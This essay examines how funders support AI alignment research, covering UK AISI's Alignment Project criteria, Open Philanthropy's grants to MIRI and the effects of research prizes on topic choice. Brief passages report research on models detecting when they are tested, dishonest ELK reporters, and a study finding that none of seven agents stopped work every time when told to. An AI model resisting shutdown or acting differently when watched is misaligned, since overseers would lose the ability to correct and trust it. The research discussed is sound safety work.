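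The payment terms could make this harder. AISI pays monthly in arrears after receiving reports on agreed milestones, and monitoring typically includes a monthly call with the sponsor. If a project can't be completed, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless the researchers have valid reasons. In Manso's model, payments tied to early success push people toward conventional methods. Whether AISI's terms do the same depends largely on how the sponsor writes the milestones. A researcher whose honest attempt failed would miss a milestone like "prove the theorem by June" but could still meet "write up what happened when we tried these two approaches". The second kind seems possible, since AISI accepts papers, code, simulations and experiments as deliverables.

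A grant's short length is less of a problem for someone with a permanent job. A tenured professor can use the money to hire a researcher for a year and continue the project after the grant ends, but the hired researcher can't. AISI would not pay for a whole four-year PhD. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

AI may also let researchers do more of some kinds of mathematical work in a year. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a researcher at Resolution, an AI safety startup, used AI agents to translate the resolution of singularities, a major theorem about the geometry of equations, into a form a computer can check. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in AI usage (roughly £100,000), which is well within the range of an Alignment Project grant. But the agents closely followed a proof that mathematicians had already written, so a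 theorist who doesn't yet know what to prove about honest reporters will save less time.

Experimental projects can show results sooner than theoretical ones. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on whether an extra stage of training can make language models better aligned, credits a grant from the Alignment Project. It appeared in September, about seven months after the awards. If AISI judges the round after one year, it will mostly see experimental papers, and the theoretical grants may look disappointing even if they were the better choices.

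### How much theory, and how many newcomers

UK AISI wanted theorists to apply. Its *Our priority research areas* arranges research questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that specialists can go straight to the part they know. When UK AISI introduced the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, it said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrates. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", and its examples included information theory, game theory and cognitive science.

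Six of the 60 funded projects give a rough idea of the mix. AISI described three in its announcement. The grantees' institutions publicised the other three, two in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and one from the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany.

| Project | Leaders and their main field | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economics | Theory |
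| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy, management science and engineering | Theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, statistics and electrical engineering | Probably theory |
| Predictable optimisers | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, physics | Theory and experiments |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, AI safety | Building a system |
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, AI safety and security | Experiments |

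A project counts as theory in this table if its main product appears to be a mathematical model or result. Two projects clearly meet that standard, a third probably does, and the optimiser project is partly theory. Four of the six projects have leaders whose main fields are outside alignment. Van Roy is the hardest to classify because he has long worked on how machines learn from rewards, which is close to alignment.

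These six projects don't show what proportion of the awards went to theory or to established researchers from other fields. AISI chose its three to show the range of the awards, and a famous university is more likely to publicise a grant. Even if the six were a random sample, finding three theoretical projects among them would be consistent with anywhere from 8 to 52 among the 60. They do show that AISI funded some of both.

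The economists' project is a good example of what such people can contribute. Bergemann and Morris study how rules and information affect behaviour, usually that of people. Unlike a person, an AI system has a designer who can make it remember some things and forget others. Bergemann and Morris plan to study how a designer could use this to influence what the system does, and the trade-offs that arise when a system adapts to its users' preferences.

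Silverstein and Ganguli will work on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Many sets of weights can do well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Their optimiser reaches solutions according to a known probability distribution. If that remains true for large modern networks, developers might be able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and toward more complex, aligned ones. The worry that training will favour simple, misaligned solutions also arises in ELK, where the dishonest reporter can be simpler than the honest one.

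Wentworth wanted funders to recruit people with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and the Alignment Project appears to have recruited people at least that skilled. It was less suited to someone like Alice. AISI welcomed applications from people "just beginning to explore" the subject, but it told a career changer who asked about credentials that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field. Lead applicants also needed an employment contract with the host institution, which ruled out most PhD students. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI might find a host to manage their grant. The grants did not cover training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

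The same list of awards includes a grant to LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the advisory board that guides the direction of the Alignment Project's research. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but did not explain in its announcement how it handled this one. LawZero's project may well have deserved the grant. It proposes a system in which one component suggests hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. Still, AISI could have removed an obvious doubt about the decision by saying who took part in it.

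### Whether the criteria work against hard problems

A proposal had to pass all five criteria. AISI has not published its marking scheme, but suppose reviewers give marks from 1 to 5 and the pass mark is 3. A speculative ELK proposal gets 5 each for relevance, innovation and team, but 2 each for feasibility and actionability. A routine proposal gets 3 for everything. The ELK proposal has 19 marks and the routine one 15, yet only the routine one passes. Any rule that requires a pass on every criterion can reject the proposal with the higher total in this way.

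A proposal on a hard problem is likely to do worst on feasibility and actionability. The applicant can't point to an accepted method because none exists, and the expected outcome is often failure. Applicants would also find it difficult to promise tangible outputs that serve industry or regulators when the problem concerns systems that don't exist yet. When applicants asked which criteria were most decisive, UK AISI said it judged forms as a whole, but that sound and novel proposals showing relevance, feasibility and practical impact were most likely to succeed. Bob could more easily show these qualities in a proposal on debate than Alice could in one on ELK.

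The best defence of the feasibility criterion is that a plan can be feasible even if the problem may not be solvable. A theorist could propose to spend a year on three ways of training an honest reporter, look for a counterexample to each, and publish the results. This plan is realistic, its outputs are clear, and the work would be useful even if all three ideas failed. ARC paid for this kind of partial progress in its ELK contest. An applicant who can't describe even a first step may be facing a hard problem or a confused one. Giving that applicant £450,000 would mean betting on the person alone. Some funders do this, but usually after an interview or when the applicant has a long record.

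The actionability criterion is harder to defend. Public spending needs some justification, and asking researchers to say who would use their results may stop them from pursuing questions that interest only themselves. But a theorist can usually invent a plausible chain of steps from a theorem to a safer product, and a reviewer can't check most of it, so the criterion may reward people who are good at inventing such stories. AISI reduced this risk by accepting a research paper as an output and by stating that it did not prefer quick benefits to distant ones.

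The awards are some evidence that the criteria didn't exclude theory. Van Roy's project is to develop a general account of how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, which is research far removed from any finished product. But theoretical work isn't always hard in the sponsors' sense, since an economist who applies familiar tools to a new subject can be fairly sure of getting a paper. Experimental work can also address a hard problem. The ELLIS project studies whether models can tell when someone is testing them, a possibility that is one reason to distrust staged thefts as a test of an honest reporter.

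A better check would be to count how many of the 740 rejected applications failed on feasibility or actionability alone. If few did, the criteria did little harm. AISI could publish those numbers without naming anyone. It could also let several reviewers each fund one proposal that failed a single criterion, which would cost little and show after a few years whether the long shots were worth funding.

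None of the five criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals to an earlier AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, were supposed to offer research that would not otherwise occur. Leaving out this requirement made the form easier to answer honestly, since almost any applicant will claim to need the money. It also meant that AISI could fund an eminent professor's next paper without asking whether the professor would have written it anyway.

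### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the government said the same in its press release. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* instead said, "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes and directed readers to its grants page.

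The notice gives no reason, but a lack of money is one plausible explanation. In February, AISI described £27 million as the total funding available, but the later page says the first round awarded more than that. If the first round used all the available funding, a second would have needed new contributions from AISI or its partners.

A staff change may also have contributed to the cancelled round. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project began, had moved to Resolution by August 2026, when he introduced himself as its chief scientist in a debate later published in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). A grant programme with research sponsors and monthly calls takes a lot of expert time, so losing a senior researcher could make it harder to run. But this is a guess from the timing, since neither Irving nor AISI has publicly linked his departure to the cancellation.

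The change hurt people who had relied on a second chance the most. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. The 41 shortlisted teams that were rejected had already spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor, and a second round could have used that work at little extra cost. Grantees on the default term who began in early 2026 will run out of money in early 2027. AISI told applicants that it might give more money to projects that needed it, but did not guarantee any.

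## Funding theorists for several years

Funders who want to support theorists for longer than the Alignment Project's default of one year have to decide when the grant will end and whether it will support a person, a project or an organisation. They also have to decide what would justify a renewal, how much notice to give before funding ends, and how much of the work they need to see.

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave four general-support grants totaling $14.6 million to MIRI, the institute that Soares ran at the time. MIRI could spend the money on whatever work it thought best, although Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about MIRI's research and published them.

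### A $500,000 grant with strong reservations

MIRI's main research agenda in 2016, Agent Foundations, concerned how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Few people outside MIRI knew enough about the subject to judge the work. Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, so it first organised a large review.

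MIRI chose five of its best recent results and, at the funder's request, favored work by newer staff. Four of the results had been written up, and four technical advisers, including Christiano, divided these so that two advisers read each one. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a member of the funder's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

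They judged the total output comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The most advanced AI has since come from deep learning, which so far supports their view. Open Philanthropy dropped the larger plan and gave MIRI $500,000 for a year.

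The funder gave that much partly because its verdict could easily be wrong. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Other funders were also unlikely to support such unusual research, and MIRI had helped draw attention to the alignment problem. The funder thought it could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

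The renewal terms were more generous than the sum. Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and it put off a deeper reassessment for two years. To pass that reassessment, MIRI would probably need a clearer case that its theory was relevant, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other benefit. Like HHMI's lenient first review, these terms meant that one slow year would not have ended the support.

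Soares told the funder that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop fundraising. MIRI would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions. It wanted to spend $5 million on these prizes, more than eighty times what the AI Alignment Prize later paid out.

### What the reviewers read

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains very different verdicts. The paper that fared best, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that updates itself. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same for its own successor, and so on. Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove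 that a system as strong as its own is trustworthy.

Fallenstein and Kumar let each version of a self-updating program rely on a slightly stronger assumption than the next. The assumptions are that certain enormous infinite sets exist. A program that has to keep working through three updates starts by assuming that three of these sets exist, its successor assumes two, and the one after that assumes one. Fallenstein and Kumar built a prototype that proves the necessary theorems automatically, but they had not yet tried it on a real self-updating program.

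The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people worldwide had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers who read the paper doubted that it mattered much for safety. One thought this obstacle would probably never arise, because advanced AI would reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic where it helped.

The other two papers concern uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so a sensible person would give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%, because the answer already follows from the definition of π. The first, *Inductive Coherence*, describes a way to assign such probabilities while respecting logical relationships. For example, mutually exclusive answers never get a total probability above 100%.

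The second paper is about learning from patterns in earlier answers when later answers take longer and longer to compute. One reviewer explained that if the answer to question n arrives eⁿ steps after the question, a forecaster has only 13 answers after a million steps, which is far too few to tell which of many forecasting rules to follow. MIRI's researchers got around this by assuming that one of the rules was already as good as possible, which the reviewer considered a strong assumption.

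Another reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive this paper's main results "in a day or two". The first reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. That reviewer also found several errors in the existing proof. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, issued a list of corrections that year.

### How much a lukewarm review can tell a funder

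MIRI had expected reviews like these. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published predictions he had sent the funder beforehand. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers, the paper on delayed answers 8%, and the one on self-updating software 10%. He was too pessimistic about the last paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer did find such flaws.

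But he had a good explanation for the other low marks. He thought neither paper on mathematical uncertainty was especially compelling alone. They interested MIRI because the simplest ways of achieving their two goals turned out to be incompatible. Trying to reconcile them led to a more general method called logical induction, the fifth result in the review. MIRI had not yet written it up, so no outside reviewer saw it.

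Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, raised a different problem with asking how hard a result would be to reproduce. He expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores, so that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that". He may be right, but worthless results can also look easy, so a funder would still need some way to tell them from useful ones.

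If reviewers are usually unimpressed by this kind of theory, whether or not it is valuable, a lukewarm review is weak evidence against it. Suppose valuable work has an 80% chance of getting a lukewarm review, and other work has a 90% chance. A funder who starts out 50% confident that the work is valuable would drop only to 47% after one lukewarm review, and to about 30% after seven in a row, provided the reviewers judged independently. If all reviews that aren't lukewarm are raves, valuable work is twice as likely to get a rave, so one rave after those seven would bring the funder back to 47%. The figures are invented, but something similar happened to MIRI the following year.

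### One enthusiastic reader

In October 2017, about a year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the early increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

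Logical induction already existed during the 2016 review, when MIRI presented it privately to Dewey and Christiano. So the extra year mattered less for producing the result than for putting it in a form that an outside expert could judge. A funder that had relied on the reviews of the separate papers would have stopped funding just before it got its best evidence.

Relying on one enthusiast is risky, though. If ten experts each have a 10% chance of liking a weak piece of work, the chance that at least one of them likes it is 65%. Open Philanthropy guarded against this by setting demanding standards for whose enthusiasm counted, but it did not say how many people were less excited. It said its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it funded the work for what it called a "nontrivial chance" of something extremely valuable.

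| Award | Sum | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |

The last two grants each began before the previous one had ended. According to MIRI (2020), the newest grant and the remainder of the 2019 one came to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. Overlapping grants are a simple way to give a grantee notice before its funding ends. If the funder had declined to renew in February 2020, MIRI would still have had some of the funder's money for the rest of the year and could have looked for other donors before it had to dismiss anyone.

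A committee set the later sums by combining its members' judgements. For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* repeats this for the next grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, paid for a much larger grant without a published explanation of what had improved.

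### Research that outsiders could not see

The favourable review covered MIRI's published work, but in 2017 MIRI began a different programme, which became its largest focus. Its researchers sought new foundations for AI that would let people understand how a system reasons, without building on the methods used to train neural networks. They kept most of this work secret by default. At the end of 2019, MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI two months later.

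Ten months later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as his main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

People who object to long grants worry that years without checks can pay for unproductive work. MIRI spent more than $7 million in 2020 alone, although not all of it went to the failed programme. But its funder, Open Philanthropy, did check. It made four decisions about MIRI in less than four years, and the last nearly tripled the average annual sum. Its committee may have learned a good deal in private, but it would have learned little from MIRI's publications, which MIRI itself warned were unrepresentative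 of its work as a whole. Asking for a report every six months would not have solved this unless someone also read the unpublished research.

A funder could do that with an arrangement like the 2016 review. When logical induction was still confidential, Dewey and Christiano heard the result in person and wrote reviews of it for the funder. Having two trusted experts read the secret work in 2018 or 2019 would have cost little compared with the grants. The experts might still have recommended more money, because an early failure on a very hard problem can look the same as an unfinished success, even to people who have seen the work.

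A later review of MIRI's secret programme would also help anyone thinking of funding something like it. Open Philanthropy (2017) published a review of a 2015 call for research proposals by the Future of Life Institute, to which it had contributed $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy asked which projects its money had been responsible for and what they had achieved. A review of MIRI's programme could cover the same questions.

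Defenders of long grants reply that early checks push researchers back to work with quick results. Open Philanthropy's 2016 terms put some of this pressure on MIRI. Impressive results in machine learning could have earned it a renewal, and the funder thought it might rate such work more highly than Agent Foundations. Once MIRI had three years of support, it could try something much less conventional. The attempt failed, but a funder who wants researchers to attack problems with no accepted method should expect many failures.

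MIRI's researchers judged their project more harshly than its funders did, and secure funding may also have made it easier for them to admit the failure. When MIRI announced it, the organisation had received more than $6 million that year and had decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. A group that needed to impress donors by January would have had a strong reason to describe the same year as promising. Soares also gave a reason for stopping that had nothing to do with the funder, which was that advanced AI might arrive before such slow work produced results.

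Several years of support also produced public work that took longer to finish. One of the 2016 papers was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on estimating answers that take too long to compute. It got very mixed reviews, and a revised version appeared in a journal in 2020. That year Kosoy and Alex Appel also developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities one has considered. A one-year grant in 2016 would have ended long before either was finished. These results may not be useful for alignment, but four years is not unusual for theory of this kind.

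### Money that outlasted the research

Open Philanthropy's support apparently ended with the 2020 grant. The four grants in the table and another $150,000 add up to $14,756,250. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives almost the same total in November 2021, and the figure on the EA Forum was still just over $14.7 million in July 2022. The most likely reason is that MIRI had less research to fund. According to MIRI (2024), it began scaling back its alignment work in late 2020, and turned to communications and governance in 2023 because it had concluded that alignment research was moving far too slowly to prevent a disaster.

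According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI planned to use the additional $150,000 to pay programmers and other technical people while they retrained for work on AI safety, which it expected to take three to six months. A grant that short might give someone like Alice enough time to learn what ELK is about, but not to work on it.

An anonymous donor tried a longer arrangement in 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes a gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million in each of the next four years, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The cap prevented MIRI from growing quickly and then running out of money. The gift covered between a third and a half of MIRI's spending in those years. MIRI did not have to pass a review to keep spending it, so it gave the organisation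 more security than any of the Open Philanthropy grants.

The gift did not give the theorists the same security. MIRI described it as a contribution to its research programme, but the only restriction it mentioned was on timing. By the time the last part became available, in 2025, MIRI was spending most of its money on communications, governance and operations. The donor may have approved of the change, since a gift to an organisation is partly a bet on its leaders' judgement. A funder who had to renew the money every two or three years would at least have had a chance to decide whether to support the change.

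In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure and raised its own money, but decided against both. Someone from MIRI explained in the comments that the leadership no longer had enough hope in this research to support it, though the commenter was still glad the research existed.

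Abram Demski, one of the AI Alignment Prize winners, was among those who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that the decision process, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding. He lost months of research even though he had a long record and MIRI had about two years of reserves.

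A supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the split, but changed their mind after talking to the team's members. The supporter came to think the researchers would be better off with their own institution, where they could choose their agenda and raise money without depending on leaders who doubted the work. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied for money for several of them but received relatively little. The supporter expected most of them to apply for grants separately, which would put them back in the same position as other independent researchers.

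MIRI's finances recovered well. It aims to hold two years of reserves so that it can hire people and begin long projects with confidence (MIRI, 2025). In early 2026 it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the philanthropist behind Good Ventures, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This was more than Open Philanthropy had ever given it at once. By the time of the gift, MIRI had mostly stopped doing the research that Open Philanthropy's grants had supported, and in 2025 it was supporting only a small amount of alignment research in-house.

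A funder who wants to support particular theorists for years could give the money to them rather than to their employer, and let them take it to another host if the employer changes direction. This avoids the problem at MIRI, but the funder then has to judge each person and loses the organisation's help in noticing when someone is stuck. Paying for a notice period, as HHMI did, is simpler and works with either kind of grant. At the $8,000 a month that Alice could earn elsewhere, six months would cost only $48,000 per researcher and would let them finish writing up what they had learned before having to look for work.

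## Testing whether the money changed what researchers worked on

Suppose Alice, who works on technical governance, wins $5,000 for an ELK proposal and is still working on ELK two years later. The prize may have kept her there, or she may have stayed because she liked the problem and had a grant from someone else. To tell which, the sponsor has to estimate what she would have done without the contest. It also has to track what she works on after she has spent the money. If she had instead returned to technical governance as soon as the $5,000 ran out, the sponsor would have bought a few weeks of work, which may be worth having, but would not have changed her research for long.

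A contest can recruit someone who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. It can also redirect someone already in the field, for example from debate to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or reward people for work they had done or were going to do anyway. Only recruiting and redirecting directly produce work that would not have happened without the contest, though rewards may encourage later work if people come to expect more prizes.

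### Ways to measure a shift

The easiest method is to ask the researchers. Garrabrant and Kosoy said that the AI Alignment Prize got them to write things they probably would not have written otherwise, or at least not then. A commenter on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* said that entering had "forced me to read more" about how complex alignment is. Respondents may want the sponsor to run another contest, and they may not remember their earlier plans well. Those who lost interest are also unlikely to reply.

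A sponsor could reduce these problems by asking on the entry form, before anyone has won, how entrants would otherwise spend the time. Judges should not see the answers. The sponsor could also ask entrants for the probability that they would have done the same work anyway. Dalrymple similarly gave a probability when he estimated how much his ELK idea owed to someone else's comment. If a hundred entrants each answered 70%, the contest produced about thirty extra pieces of work.

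Another method is to compare what winners and people who narrowly lost work on afterwards. In the ELK contest, which awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, this could detect only a very large effect. If all of these went to different people and half of the people with honourable mentions were still working on ELK two years later, chance alone could produce a gap of 25 percentage points between the groups.

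The comparison also measures the effect of winning, not the effect of holding the contest. If the contest drew all 56 people to ELK and they all stayed, the comparison would show no difference between winners and losers, even though the contest had changed what all of them worked on. To measure the contest's full effect, the sponsor would need to compare these people with similar people who never heard about it, or compare ELK with a similar problem that had no prize.

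The Alignment Project allows a somewhat better comparison, between its 60 funded projects and the 41 that reached the final stage but weren't funded. Both groups had help from a research sponsor. But the panel presumably chose the 60 because it thought they were better, so they might have outperformed the other 41 even without the money. AISI could avoid this problem by choosing at random among proposals it considered about equally good.

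Counting papers and staff by topic includes people who never entered a prize contest, but many things besides the money affect the counts. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, so a topic whose workforce doubled over those years only kept its share of the field. Researchers may also change their labels. Someone may stop using the term "ELK" and do similar research under the name "lie detection", or put "alignment" in the title of a paper they would have written anyway.

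### The price of a new topic

The best general evidence on redirecting scientists comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied grants that the NIH reserves for narrow topics. These grants have some of the same aims as alignment prizes. According to Myers, NIH staff use them to fill "portfolio gaps", and the director of one NIH institute said they could open up neglected fields and support risky work that ordinary peer review might reject.

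In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) first checked whether winning such a grant changed what a scientist did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a sponsor that checked after two years would have seen a success that might have almost disappeared by year six.

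He then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. For each topic, he knew how much the NIH had set aside, usually $2 million to $3 million, and which scientists had applied. He also measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the topic, giving more weight to rare terms that appeared in both. If scientists apply for topics far from their earlier work only when the sum is large, he could infer from their choices how much extra money makes up for the distance.

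The NIH had to offer about four times as much money to make up for a topic that was one standard deviation less similar to a scientist's past work. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. For a change of about 30%, scientists would expect roughly $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants pays.

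One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Projects within one standard deviation of the average distance from that work include a trial of a dengue vaccine on monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Most outsiders would say all three are in the same field.

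Similarity also affected who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about a hundred times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

On these figures, ARC's $274,000 in ELK prizes would not have paid for even one moderate change of direction, but Myers's estimate is probably much too high for newcomers like Alice. A biomedical grant has to pay for a laboratory, where a single piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000, while a theorist who takes up ELK mainly needs time to read. Winners can also keep prize money for themselves, so a dollar of it is worth more to them than a dollar of grant money, and newcomers have no established line of research to give up. The estimate may be closer for a professor who would have to learn a new subject after twenty years on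 another.

Myers also found that more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants, a benefit that could justify the cost. He knew of no grant that paid scientists only to change their focus, without expecting papers from the same money. Open Philanthropy's $150,000 for programmers retraining in AI safety came close.

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical research teams, suggests that researchers who leave their familiar areas may produce less influential work, and that the most effective way to support a topic is to fund people already working on it. This is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's advice to bring in outsiders. Funding experienced researchers makes sense when a subject has many of them, but hardly anyone had experience with ELK in 2022.

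### Topics that grow after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied whole topics instead of individual scientists. It covered 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and 11,539 topics associated with the winners. It matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years, as measured by papers, citations and several counts of the scientists involved.

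The prizewinning topics began to diverge from the matched topics the year after the prize. Ten years later, they had 40% more papers, 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists than the matched topics. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing their first paper. In the topics for which Jin and colleagues had funding data, differences in NIH funding did not explain the growth.

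These numbers look good for a sponsor who wants to recruit people, but Jin and colleagues were careful not to claim that the prizes caused the growth. A committee of experts may be able to tell that a topic is about to grow faster, even if it has grown no faster than others until then. If the committee chose the topic for that reason, the topic would have grown without the prize.

Their definition of a prizewinning topic is also loose. They counted every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which came to about four topics per award. Many of these were presumably not what the prize was for. Some of the growth may therefore reflect the kind of field prizewinners work in. About 40% of the topics did not outgrow their matches.

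Prize money seemed to matter less than other features. Prizes with any money attached were associated with 1.9% more growth in citations, compared with 5.3% for prizes specific to one discipline. Prizes for recent work had a stronger association than either. This is consistent with the farm machinery contests, where medals attracted more entrants than cash did, and with Slepnev's view that the AI Alignment Prize lacked prestige.

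Neither study applies easily to alignment. Myers studied established scientists who knew how to make progress on the topics the NIH proposed. Jin and colleagues studied prizes for research that already filled ten or more papers, and a young scientist who sees someone win such a prize learns that the topic can support a career. ARC offered money for ideas about a problem nobody had solved. A newcomer who saw that no proposal had earned the $50,000 prize might reasonably have concluded that the topic could not support a career.

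### What some of the winners did next

Thornley has the clearest record of staying with a topic. When he won $16,000 in 2023 for his work on the shutdown problem, he wrote that he intended to keep investigating it, and he has done so for more than three years. The first experiments with his training method followed in 2024. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) sets out the theory at length, and he revised it in July 2026.

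He has also found collaborators. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested his method on more capable systems. They put an agent through the same small maze many times, with a button that delays shutdown, and rewarded it for collecting coins. On attempt i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, c is the value of the coins it collects, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length.

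Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. If it collects every available coin on the third attempt, its reward is 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

A language model trained this way was tested on new written descriptions of such mazes. It chose the best option for whichever length it picked, and it scored 0.96 for randomness, where an even split between the two lengths scores 1. Choosing from five listed options is very different from running a company's computers, and Cullen and colleagues call their results early evidence.

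Other people have taken up the subject. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the assumptions behind Thornley's theorems. In October 2026, Thornley was among the researchers who tested whether AI agents stop work when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that none of seven models complied every time.

At $400 a day, the $16,000 prize covers forty days of work, so it can't have paid for all this, and universities must have paid for most of it. If the prize had a lasting effect, it was probably by raising Thornley's reputation or confidence, or by attracting collaborators. It may not have affected his choice of topic, since he had already proved two theorems and worked out a detailed proposal before he won. He also still works on the ethics of future generations, and in 2026 he posted about other ways to train AI systems.

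Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round of the ELK contest and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He later joined ARC, where he is now vice president of research and has led much of its work on estimation. This was a very good outcome for ARC, which ran the contest partly to find people to hire. The field gained less, because Hilton already worked at OpenAI and had co-written a well-known test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. He changed employers and moved from experiments toward theory, so he is a better example of a researcher being redirected than of one being recruited. The contest may also only have sped up a move he would have made anyway.

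Sam Marks, who won $20,000 for his continuity proposal, was studying mathematics at Harvard. His 2023 paper with the physicist Max Tegmark, *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how language models internally represent the difference between true and false statements. Its subject is close to ELK's, but its method is very different because it used simple statements whose truth people could check. Adam Jermyn, who won with Nicholas Schiefer for a proposal about compression, was an astrophysicist and later joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. The contest might have recruited both men to alignment research, but someone who spends days on an ELK proposal is probably already thinking about a career in alignment.

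Others went on to different problems. Beth Barnes and Derek Shiller were both credited with the idea of training a sequence of reporters. Barnes built up a team at ARC that tests what AI systems can do, and it became the independent organisation METR. Shiller has since published on whether AI systems could be conscious. Alexander Turner spent several years developing his AI Alignment Prize work on side effects into theorems about when AI systems seek power, then turned to steering language models by changing their internal states.

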